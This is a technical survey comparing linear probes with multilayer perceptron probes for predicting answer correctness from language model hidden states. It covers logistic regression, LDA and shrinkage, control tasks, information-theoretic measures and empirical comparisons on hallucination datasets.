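# Does adding depth to a probe help? Linear and multilayer perceptron readouts of language model hidden states

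## Probes on hidden states and what an extra layer adds

A probe is a small classifier trained on the internal activations of a larger neural network whose weights stay fixed. Researchers often train probes on language models to predict correctness. Such a probe takes activations from around the time the model processes an answer and outputs a probability that the answer is right. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe first passes the activations through one or more hidden layers of nonlinear units. It can fit patterns that a linear probe cannot, but it has far more weights to train, and researchers disagree on whether predicting correctness requires the hidden layers.

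### Hidden states

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes a token's vector using only its current vector and those of the tokens before it (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*). A hidden state is the vector at one token position after one layer. In "The earth is round", the hidden state at "The" contains nothing about the rest of the sentence, while the state at "round" can contain information from all of it. Most correctness probes therefore use the state at the last token. Some pool over positions instead, such as the linear probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which averages the weighted sum over every token.

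The choice of layer matters too. OPT-6.7b, an open model that Facebook released in 2022, has 32 layers, so a sentence of twenty tokens produces 640 hidden states. A typical probe uses one of them, a vector of 4,096 numbers.

### Where correctness probes came from

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced linear probes for networks that classify images. They trained a separate linear classifier on each layer's output to predict the image's category, without letting this training change the network. They compared the probes to thermometers, which can take readings in many places without changing what they measure. In ResNet-50, an image classification network, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block.

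Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a classifier with three hidden layers, of 256, 128 and 64 units, to tell true statements from false ones. They assembled 6,084 statements on six topics, among them cities, animals and chemical elements, and recorded hidden states as OPT-6.7b and Llama 2 7B processed them. They tested on each topic after training on the other five. At the best layer, accuracy averaged 71% for OPT and 83% for Llama 2. They did not report results for a linear probe. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, compared the same classifier design with a linear probe on these statements, using a newer model and mixing topics between training and test data. Both probes separated true from false almost perfectly.

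Azaria and Mitchell wanted a filter that would run alongside a model and mark or delete false statements before a user saw them. When OPT-6.7b was instead asked directly whether statements were true, with three or five worked examples in the prompt, its accuracy averaged 54%. This argument for probes is now weaker, because Haller and colleagues found that prompting Llama 3.1 8B also separated the same statements almost perfectly. A probe still takes less computation, because it reuses hidden states that the model computes anyway, and it can run before an answer exists. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), for example, predicts success from activations before generation starts. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a probe to end a model's reasoning once an intermediate answer looked good enough. This cut the tokens generated on a set of mathematics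 problems by 19% with no change in accuracy. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) uses a probe in reinforcement learning to estimate the reward a response will earn.

### Training a probe

*LUMOS* (2026) trains its probes in a typical way. For each question, it takes one correct answer, labeled 1, and one incorrect answer, labeled 0. It runs the question with each answer through the model and saves the hidden state at the last token after every layer. It then fits a separate linear probe for each layer and keeps the layer whose probe does best on a validation set.

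In other studies, the model writes answers that must then be graded. Zhang and colleagues had a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, find each intermediate answer and compare it with the known solution. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues, 2026) used approximate text matching against a reference answer, which counts a request for clarification as an error. A probe trained on such labels also learns the grader's mistakes.

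Researchers split the labelled states into three sets. The training set is used to fit the probe's weights. The validation set, which some papers call the development set, is used for every other choice, such as which layer to use, how many hidden units to include, and when to stop training. The test set gives the final score and should play no part in any choice. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* evaluated its chosen probe on the test set exactly once. A validation score is less trustworthy because the chosen settings did well partly by luck on that particular data. The effect of luck grows with the number of settings tried, and MLP probes have more settings to try than linear probes.

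The way the data is split also matters, because states from the same chain of reasoning closely resemble each other. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) splits its data by question, so no probe is tested on a state from a chain it trained on. Bhandari and colleagues sampled 32 responses per question and also split by question, with 20,000 questions for training, 2,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing. Without this precaution, a probe can do well by recognising the question, and a probe with more weights probably has more to gain from doing so.

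Fitting a probe means adjusting its weights to reduce a penalty called cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the probe gives to the true label. If that probability is 0.9, the penalty is 0.11, and if it is 0.1, the penalty is 2.30. Researchers usually add regularisation, a further penalty on large weights that limits how closely the probe can fit noise. For a linear probe this is a convex problem, as Alain and Bengio point out, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. There is no such guarantee for an MLP, and runs from different random starting weights give different probes. Azaria and Mitchell averaged three runs. Levinstein and Herrmann kept the best of ten for each dataset and layer, which tends to raise the reported accuracy.

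### The formulas

The usual linear probe is logistic regression. For a hidden state h it computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where w is a list of weights as long as h, w · h is the weighted sum, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. A score of 0 becomes 0.5 and a score of 2 becomes 0.88.

A probe with one hidden layer computes

p = σ(v · ReLU(Wh + c) + b)

Each row of the matrix W defines a separate weighted sum of the hidden state, to which the matching entry in c is added. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The second list of weights, v, then combines the results.

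The extra layer makes the probe nonlinear only because of the ReLU. Without it, the score would be v · (Wh + c) + b, which multiplies out to (Wᵀv) · h + (v · c + b), another weighted sum plus a constant. A stack of any number of linear layers is therefore still a linear probe. *Neural Networks*, an online teaching text, describes how a network with ReLU divides the input space into regions with flat boundaries and applies a different linear rule in each.

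For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, logistic regression has 4,097 parameters, made up of 4,096 weights and one constant. Adding a hidden layer of 256 units, the width used in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, brings the count to 1,049,089, with 256 × 4,096 weights and 256 constants going into the layer and 256 weights and one constant coming out. Azaria and Mitchell's three hidden layers add only 40,960 more, about 4%, so nearly all of the extra parameters come with the first hidden layer. But even the linear probe is often large for its training data. It can fit any labels on 4,097 examples, unless the points are arranged in some special way, and Azaria and Mitchell had only roughly 5,000 to train on, so regularisation is a concern at every depth.

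Papers count layers in different ways, which makes them easy to misread. Zhang and colleagues call a perceptron with one hidden layer "two-layer", counting its two sets of weights, and use a hidden size of 0 to mean a linear probe. Azaria and Mitchell say their classifier has three hidden layers, but Levinstein and Herrmann describe it as having "four fully connected layers", and Haller and colleagues call it a "3-layer" network. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, includes a version with only two hidden layers under the original name. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, use the clearest labels, MLP-1 and MLP-2, which give the number of hidden layers. Below, probe depth means the number of hidden layers, so a linear probe has a depth of zero.

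### A pattern that needs a hidden layer

Exclusive-or is the standard example of a function that a weighted sum cannot compute. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, x and y, each either 0 or 1, and the label was 1 when exactly one of them was 1. A linear probe computes the score ux + vy + b, which must be positive for label 1 and negative for label 0. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) require u + b > 0 and v + b > 0, and adding these gives u + v + 2b > 0. The points (0, 0) and (1, 1) require b < 0 and u + v + b < 0, and adding these gives u + v + 2b < 0. The two sums contradict each other, so no choice of u, v and b works.

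Two hidden units, ReLU(x + y) and ReLU(x + y − 1), are enough. The score is the first minus twice the second, minus 0.5.

| x | y | Label | First unit | Second unit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −0.5 |

Bhandari and colleagues built a correctness task with this structure by appending "True" or "False" to answers the model had written. The label is 1 for "True" after a correct answer or "False" after a wrong one, and 0 otherwise, which is exclusive-or with the labels swapped. They balanced the four combinations so that neither the answer nor the appended word alone predicts the label, which removes shortcuts such as answer length.

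A linear probe may still work on this task. The algebra rules it out only if the hidden state holds the two facts separately and nothing more. The language model processes the appended word after the answer, so its nonlinear layers may already have computed whether the two agree. If the result lies along its own direction in the hidden state, a linear probe can detect it.

### Measuring a probe

The most common score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. If a probe gives three correct answers 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two incorrect answers 0.7 and 0.2, the correct answer scores higher in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

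AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, whereas accuracy also depends on the cutoff the researcher sets between "right" and "wrong". When Azaria and Mitchell tested their classifier on sentences that OPT-6.7b had generated, the AUROC at layer 28 was 0.76 but accuracy was only 64%, because too many sentences scored above the cutoff of 0.5. They then used 30% of the sentences to choose a better cutoff, which averaged 0.88, and accuracy on the rest was 71%.

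Calibration is how closely a probe's probabilities match the share of answers that are right. If a probe gives ten answers a probability of 0.8 and only five are right, it is overconfident by 0.3. Expected calibration error is the average size of such gaps across groups of similar predictions, weighted by group size. For example, if 51 of 60 answers scored at 0.9 are right (85%) and 16 of 40 scored at 0.3 are right (40%), the gaps are 0.05 and 0.10, and the expected calibration error is 0.07. Zhang and colleagues tested probes for six models on four datasets and got an error of 0.10 or less in 21 of the 24 cases.

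AUROC and calibration measure different things, so a probe can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, halving all of a well-calibrated probe's probabilities leaves its AUROC unchanged but ruins its calibration. Picking the best of several answers requires only a good ranking, while a rule such as "stop reasoning at 0.9" also requires calibrated probabilities.

### Prediction and interpretation

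One practical reason to compare linear and MLP probes is to find out which better predicts correctness on new cases. Good test data can settle this for a given model and task, and an engineer who wants a filter doesn't need to know how the better probe gets its result.

A probe's score is weaker evidence about the language model itself. Hewitt and Liang ask whether a successful probe reveals something the representation encodes or has just learned the task. They point out that if a hidden state preserved everything about the input, a flexible enough probe with enough data could learn any task from it. They therefore compare the probe's accuracy with its accuracy on a matched task with random labels. Alain and Bengio had already noted that a later layer can never contain more information about the input than an earlier one, yet their linear probes did better on later layers because a linear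 classifier could use the information there more easily.

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compares logistic regression with a multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe that has 128 hidden ReLU units. It follows the usual reasoning that if the deeper classifier is substantially better, a linear direction does not capture the whole signal. That is reasonable provided the linear probe was trained as well as possible. If it was badly regularised, an MLP could outperform it even where a single direction would have been enough. Similar performance is no easier to interpret, since the MLP may have had too little data to find a nonlinear pattern that was there. Both possibilities matter for the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models store concepts as directions in their activations, but they need not concern an engineer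 building a filter.

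## What theory and control tasks say about deeper probes

### When a weighted sum is already the best rule

A hidden layer can improve predictions only if the best possible rule is not a weighted sum. In one simple case it is. Suppose the hidden states of correct answers follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean μ₁, and those of incorrect answers follow one with mean μ₀. Suppose also that both have the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each activation varies and how the activations vary together. The best classifier compares how likely a hidden state h is under each distribution. Subtracting the logarithms of the two densities gives

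log p(h | correct) − log p(h | incorrect) = −½(h − μ₁)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ₁) + ½(h − μ₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ₀)

Multiplied out, each half contains the squared term hᵀΣ⁻¹h. The two copies have opposite signs and cancel, which leaves

(μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹h − ½(μ₁ᵀΣ⁻¹μ₁ − μ₀ᵀΣ⁻¹μ₀)

Suppose the hidden states for correct and incorrect answers follow Gaussian distributions with means μ₁ and μ₀ and the same covariance Σ. The log-odds that an answer is correct are then a weighted sum of the hidden state's coordinates plus a constant, with weights w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀). The proportion of correct answers affects only the constant. Logistic regression has this form, so with enough data it reaches the best possible predictions and no MLP can beat it.

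If the two classes have different covariances, Σ₁ and Σ₀, the squared terms no longer cancel. The log ratio becomes

−½hᵀ(Σ₁⁻¹ − Σ₀⁻¹)h + (Σ₁⁻¹μ₁ − Σ₀⁻¹μ₀)ᵀh + constant

and the boundary between the classes is curved. This could happen if correct answers produce similar hidden states while errors vary widely. Take a single activation that averages zero in both classes, with a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers and 2 for incorrect ones. The log ratio is 0.69 − 0.375h², which is positive when h lies between −1.36 and 1.36. If the classes are equally common, this rule is right 66% of the time, whereas the best single cutoff is right 58% of the time. An MLP needs only two hidden units here, because ReLU(h) + ReLU(−h) is the distance of h from zero.

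### Difference of means, LDA and shrinkage

The formula w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀) also gives two quick ways to build a linear probe. The difference-of-means method ignores the covariance Σ and uses μ₁ − μ₀ as the weights. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) estimates Σ from the data and uses the full formula, which reduces the weight on directions that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the label.

The choice of linear method can matter more than depth. Suppose two independent activations both average 1 higher for correct answers, but within each class the first has a standard deviation of 10 and the second a standard deviation of 1. Difference of means weights them equally and gets an AUROC of 0.56. LDA gives the noisy activation a hundredth of the other's weight and gets 0.76. Both probes are linear, so an MLP that reached 0.76 on this data would gain no advantage over LDA from its hidden layer.

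LDA's own weakness is that Σ is hard to estimate. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, Σ has 8,390,656 distinct entries. With fewer than 4,098 examples, the estimate has no inverse. With somewhat more examples, the inverse exists but is unreliable. If every direction truly had a variance of 1, an estimate from about 8,200 examples would give variances from roughly 0.09 to 2.9, according to the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result about random matrices. LDA divides by these variances, so sampling error alone would lead it to give some directions about twelve times the weight they deserve.

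Covariance shrinkage reduces this problem by mixing the estimate Σ̂ with a matrix that treats all directions alike:

Σ_λ = (1 − λ)Σ̂ + λsI

Here s is the average variance, I is the identity matrix and λ is between 0 and 1. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary LDA, and setting it to 1 gives difference of means. At λ = 0.5, the variances in the example would run from about 0.54 to 1.96 instead. Researchers can choose λ on a validation set. Logistic regression doesn't estimate Σ explicitly, but a penalty on large weights has a similar effect. Comparing a well-tuned MLP with unshrunk LDA or unpenalized logistic regression may therefore make linear probes look weaker than they are.

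Probes with curved boundaries have more to estimate, since each class needs its own covariance. In *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) tested a Gaussian probe on grammatical properties such as number and tense, using hidden states from Google's language model multilingual BERT. Each hidden state contains 768 activations. With 50 activations chosen at random, the Gaussian probe averaged 80% accuracy, compared with 73% for a linear probe the researchers designed. With all 768, it averaged 87%, compared with 93% for the linear probe. They attribute the Gaussian probe's lower accuracy on the full set to activations that do not follow a Gaussian distribution, though the larger number of covariances to estimate may also have contributed.

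### When the class means are equal

Logistic regression fails completely when the two classes have the same mean. Let y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and let π be the share of correct answers. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the weights is the average of (p − y)h. With all weights at zero, the best constant gives every answer the probability p = π, and the gradient is

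π(1 − π)(μ₀ − μ₁)

If μ₁ = μ₀, the gradient at zero weights is zero, and because the loss is convex, zero weights minimize it. The best logistic regression therefore gives every answer the same probability, and its AUROC is exactly 0.5. When the means differ, gradient descent from zero weights starts in the difference-of-means direction.

An MLP may still separate classes that have equal means. In the exclusive-or example, both classes have the mean (0.5, 0.5), yet an MLP with two hidden units separates them perfectly. The two bell curves with different spreads also have equal means, and logistic regression does not find even the single cutoff that classifies them correctly 58% of the time.

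This result is central to concept erasure, which aims to remove a property such as gender from a model's representations. *LEACE* (2023) contains a more general proof. If the class means are equal, no linear predictor can do better than a constant under any convex loss. Conversely, if no linear predictor beats a constant under cross-entropy, the means must be equal. The LEACE method makes the means equal while changing the representations as little as possible. On BERT's representations of short biographies, it reduced logistic regression's accuracy at predicting gender to chance, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

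He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, point out several limits. The guarantee covers only the data used to fit the eraser, because the means may differ slightly in new data. Nonlinear predictors may still recover the property. AUROC measures ranking, so some other linear score may rank answers better than chance even though logistic regression cannot. For example, suppose 90% of correct answers score 1 and the rest score −9, while 90% of incorrect answers score −1 and the rest score 9. Both classes average zero, but a correct answer outscores an incorrect one 81% of the time.

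He and colleagues also found that a property can remain linearly readable within groups after an eraser has removed it overall. After they erased information about chest tubes from representations of chest X-rays, probes could still detect whether a patient had a tube among patients with the same diagnosis. A correctness probe could face a similar problem if the direction separating right from wrong answers differed between topics. A linear probe would have to use one direction for all topics, while an MLP could learn a different rule for each.

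Real data rarely have exactly equal means, so a linear probe usually has some signal it can use. But a linear probe's failure does not show that the information is missing.

### Control tasks

Success is hard to interpret too, since the probe may simply have learned the task. Hewitt and Liang used control tasks to measure how easily probes can do this. They studied ELMo, a language model from 2018, and trained probes to give each word in a sentence one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe has to recognise the word from its hidden state and memorise its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

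Hewitt and Liang compared a linear probe with MLP-1 and MLP-2. All three used softmax, the version of σ for more than two classes. The default MLPs had 1,000 units in each hidden layer. In a narrow version, they cut this to 10 and restricted the linear probe to 10 weighted sums, from which it computed the scores for all 45 tags.

| Version | Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
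|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Default | MLP-1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Default | MLP-2 | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Narrow | Linear | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Narrow | MLP-1 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Narrow | MLP-2 | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

In the default version, adding one hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones. The small gain on real tags could therefore come from the MLP's greater ability to memorise. Narrowing the MLPs barely reduced their accuracy and made them much more selective. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way to regularise probes at the time, but it did not reliably help. With 40% dropout, MLP-1's selectivity was 4.1.

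The MLPs also made different errors from the linear probes. They were better at telling nouns from adjectives, but they often tagged singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP detected signs of a plural and signs of a name separately and then combined them, which would mean that the plural-name tag came from the probe and not from ELMo.

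Depth helped more on a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. The simplest probe was bilinear, meaning that it multiplied activations from two words' hidden states and took a weighted sum of the products. With default settings it scored 89.0%, MLP-1 scored 92.3% and MLP-2 scored 93.9%. Better regularisation narrowed the gap, and in the main results the best bilinear probe reached 91.0% and the best MLP-2 reached 94.7%. Selectivity was low for all these probes, but Hewitt and Liang concluded that a bilinear probe cannot extract some of the information about sentence structure.

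Correctness probes have no obvious equivalent of this control, because answers rarely recur the way words do. A researcher could approximate it by sampling many answers to each question, giving each question a random label, and testing the probe on new answers to the same questions.

### Linear probes can memorise too

Linear probes can memorise. Hewitt and Liang's default linear probe got 71.2% of the random tags right. In 1965, the information theorist Thomas Cover worked out how many labellings a linear rule can fit. In d dimensions, it can fit any labelling of up to d + 1 points in general position (with no special arrangement), which gives the earlier figure of 4,097 examples. Each label can be written as an equation, w · h + b = 1 or w · h + b = −1, so d + 1 points give d + 1 equations in d + 1 unknowns, and a solution exists.

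For a larger number of points N, the number of labellings a linear rule can fit is

2 × [C(N − 1, 0) + C(N − 1, 1) + … + C(N − 1, d)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Four points in a plane have 16 possible labellings, and the formula gives 14. If the points are the corners of a square, the missing two are exclusive-or and its reverse. When N is 2(d + 1), a linear rule can fit exactly half of all labellings.

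For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, that halfway point is 8,194 examples. Azaria and Mitchell's dataset has roughly 5,000, so a linear probe could fit virtually every possible labelling of it, including random ones. Perfect training accuracy on such a dataset is therefore no evidence that the hidden states encode truth. Regularisation makes fitting random labels less likely, because separating them usually takes large weights.

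Memorising random labels for training examples does not help a probe on unrelated new examples, so a held-out test exposes it. Memorisation in the control task is harder to detect because the same words appear in both the training and test data. Placing each question in only the training set or the test set guards against the same problem in correctness data.

### The case for the strongest probe

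Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that researchers should use the best-performing probe they can find, however complex it is. In their view, the purpose of probing is to estimate the mutual information between a label T and a representation R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, measured in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the representation is known. Nobody can calculate H(T | R) directly, but a probe q provides an upper limit. Its expected cross-entropy on new data is

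H_q(T | R) = H(T | R) + KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, so

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

If half the answers are right, the entropy H(T) is 1 bit. A linear probe with a cross-entropy of 0.6 bits then shows that the hidden states contain at least 0.4 bits about correctness. An MLP with a cross-entropy of 0.5 bits gives a better estimate, at least 0.5 bits. By this argument, the best probe is the one that predicts new data best, which can be the linear probe if the MLP overfits.

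Pimentel and colleagues also criticised control tasks. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes for their selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising. They saw no reason to penalise memorisation, since memory is part of knowing a language. They read the MLP's mistakes on words ending in "s" as a reason to use a better probe, not a simpler one. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) narrowed the disagreement by arguing that randomising the labels and randomising the representations are equivalent controls.

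But Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of mutual information. BERT almost certainly gives different sentences different vectors, so in principle one could recover the sentence from its vectors, which means the vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. The same reasoning applies to correctness. The text of a question and an answer usually determines whether the answer is right, so any hidden states that preserve the text also preserve that information, even if the model had computed nothing about correctness.

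Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues also show how far a real probe can be from the theoretical limit. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word a single vector regardless of context. BERT's vectors should contain at least as much information about parts of speech. Yet BERT did better in only five of eleven languages, even though they trained 50 MLPs for each estimate and kept the best. In Turkish, the remaining uncertainty about part of speech was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. They attribute such results to limited training data. They concluded that the field needed a formal measure of how easy information is to extract, and that the number of layers in a probe was not an adequate measure.

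### Measuring ease of extraction

Voita and Titov (2020) proposed such a measure in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. In their setup, Alice has the hidden states and the labels, while Bob has only the hidden states. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, she needs −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ) bits, which is the probe's total cross-entropy. But Bob does not have the probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to convey it. Voita and Titov calculate this total in two ways.

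The variational code includes the cost of the weights directly:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β[Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | hᵢ)]

Here α is a distribution over the weights θ that Alice and Bob agree on beforehand, and β is the distribution after training. The first term grows as training must specify the weights more precisely, and the second is the average code length of the labels.

The online code sends the labels in blocks. Alice sends the first block without a probe. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use it to encode the next block, and so on. With K possible labels and a first block of t₁ examples, the total is

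L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block | probe trained on earlier blocks)

A probe that needs a lot of data uses more bits on the early blocks. Suppose there are 1,000 right-or-wrong labels in blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 600. The first block takes 100 bits with either probe. If a linear probe then needs 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 bits per label on the remaining blocks, its total is 600 bits. If an MLP needs 1.0, 0.8 and 0.45, its total is 630 bits. The linear probe has the shorter code even though the MLP ends up more accurate.

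Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment with MLP-2. On ELMo's lowest layer, which represents words without their context, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). The variational code was still shorter for the real tags, at 163 kilobits against 267 for the random ones. On the next layer, it took 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones. Of the ten probe designs they tried on the lowest layer, eight were more accurate on the random tags, but all ten gave shorter codes for the real tags. All ten were MLPs with one or two hidden layers, so the experiment does not compare MLPs with linear probes. It suggests a fairer way to do so, in which an extra layer must save more bits on the labels than are needed to encode the layer itself.

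Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, took another approach. They define information relative to a family V of allowed predictors:

H_V(Y | X) = the lowest expected value of −log f[x](y) over all f in V

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

Here ∅ means that the predictor sees no input. If V includes every possible predictor, this "V-information" equals ordinary mutual information. If V includes only logistic regressions, it measures the information a linear probe can use. In the exclusive-or example, with the four points equally likely, V-information is 0 bits for logistic regression and 1 bit for MLPs with two hidden units. In these terms, the LEACE result is that V-information for logistic regression is zero exactly when the class means are equal.

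Unlike mutual information, V-information can increase through computation. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains the same information as the original but is useless to a reader who cannot decrypt it. Later layers could help Alain and Bengio's linear probes by increasing V-information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses the concept to compare representations and notes that a label stored in a highly nonlinear form can have high mutual information but low usable information.

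V-information never decreases when the probe family grows. An MLP can copy any linear probe, because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, so two hidden units are enough to reproduce a weighted sum. With unlimited data and perfect training, an MLP therefore never has a higher cross-entropy than a linear probe. If it does worse on new data of the same kind, the cause is limited data or imperfect training. Xu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the estimation error that shrinks with more data but is larger for more complex families. A measured difference between depths therefore combines the extra information a hidden layer can use with the extra error from fitting that layer.

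### Earlier comparisons on grammar

Researchers compared probes mostly on grammar before they began comparing them for correctness. *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models* (Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues, 2023) is the largest comparison. They built 247 tasks in 42 languages, such as identifying the tense of an English verb or the case of a Finnish noun, with 2,000 training examples each. Their standard probe had one hidden layer of 50 units, and they tested it on multilingual BERT and a similar model, XLM-RoBERTa. They then tried four variations: removing the ReLU, doubling the hidden layer's width, adding a second hidden layer and removing the hidden layer. Each variation changed average accuracy by less than 0.25 percentage points.

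No target word appeared in both the training and test data, so a probe could not benefit from memorising the labels of particular words. This may be one reason the MLPs had no advantage. An average over 247 tasks could also hide a few where depth helped.

Stańczak and colleagues found a benefit from one hidden layer but described the difference between one and two as negligible. They measured mutual information as a share of the total uncertainty about the label. With 500 randomly chosen activations, MLP-1 and MLP-2 both captured 80%, against 74% for a linear probe. With 100, the figures were 43%, 44% and 35%. This measure depends on a probe's probabilities as well as its final choice, so an MLP could score higher without getting more answers right. They also trained each probe to work with any subset of the activations, setting the rest to zero, and a nonlinear probe may handle missing inputs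 better.

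## Comparisons on answers supplied by the experimenter

### What the setting controls

In the supplied-answer setting, the experimenter gives the language model a question with an answer attached, and the probe reads the hidden state at the end of that answer. Each question usually appears twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, so about half of the examples are correct. The labels come with the dataset, so the experimenter doesn't need a grader. Some papers call this the paired-example paradigm.

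Pairing removes any signal that depends on the question alone. If a probe detected only that a question was hard, it would give the right and wrong answers the same score, and its AUROC would be 0.5. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports this effect for methods that sample several answers from a model and measure how much they disagree. These methods do not use the supplied answer, and none scored above 0.541 on any of four datasets. Linear probes scored at least 0.904 on the same data. Aiersilan attributes the gap to the setting and expects sampling to do better on answers the model writes itself.

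Pairing right and wrong answers does not remove differences in how they were written. In HaluEval, which several of these comparisons use, a language model wrote the wrong answers, so a probe could score well by recognising that model's style. Aiersilan's version of HaluEval also put a passage containing the relevant facts before each question. In that version, one measure of how widely the model's first layer spread its attention over earlier tokens separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.866 to 0.941. The first layer has done very little processing, so much of this signal probably comes from how closely the answer matches the passage.

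### Logistic regression against an MLP

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) has the most detailed comparison in this setting. Lee, Seo and Lim tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B on three datasets. TruthfulQA (4,135 examples) covers common misconceptions, while HaluEval's dialogue set (20,000) and FaithDial (5,848) contain conversations with accurate and inaccurate replies. They used five-fold cross-validation for each combination of model and dataset, and probed the hidden state of the last token at the layer where logistic regression did best.

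| Probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.834 |
| Shrinkage LDA | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression without a penalty | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression with a strong penalty | 0.952 |
| MLP with one hidden layer of 256 units | 0.952 |

The MLP stayed within 0.002 of the penalised logistic regression in all nine combinations. With every model, it scored 0.001 higher on TruthfulQA and 0.001 lower on HaluEval. On FaithDial it was level or slightly behind. The choice of layer may have slightly favoured logistic regression, since the MLP might have done best at a different layer.

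Lee and colleagues also tested Azaria and Mitchell's MLP design, which averaged only 0.919. They attribute this to the boundary between right and wrong answers being linear, but the 256-unit MLP had to learn the same boundary and matched logistic regression, so the cause must be the older probe's design or training. A researcher who had tested only the older probe would have concluded that hidden layers make predictions worse.

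They split the data into five parts and balanced the labels across them, but do not mention keeping all answers to a question together. TruthfulQA has about five answers per question, so a probe may have trained on answers very similar to those in the test set. They also trained probes on random labels and got an AUROC of 0.500, which rules out some errors in the procedure but not this overlap, because similar answers are far more likely to share a real label than a random one.

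### Why the linear probes differ

The largest gap in the table, 0.118, is between two linear probes. Shrinkage LDA closes 0.086 of it, or 73%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the signal looks complex mainly because the covariance is hard to estimate, not because the signal is nonlinear. Penalised logistic regression closes the rest of the gap and is also linear, so no part of the 0.118 requires a hidden layer. Lee and colleagues suggest that LDA falls short because the hidden states are not quite Gaussian or because the penalty in logistic regression helps select useful activations. Another possible reason is that the Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage they use is designed to estimate the covariance matrix accurately, not to give the best classification.

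Although the class means differ along only one direction, other directions can help a lot by cancelling noise. Suppose one activation averages 1 higher for correct answers and contains two independent sources of noise, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A second activation shares the larger noise and contains nothing else. The first activation has an AUROC of 0.63, and the second has 0.5 because its distribution is the same in both classes. Subtracting the second from the first removes the shared noise and raises the AUROC to 0.92. Difference of means does not make this subtraction because it gives the second activation no weight.

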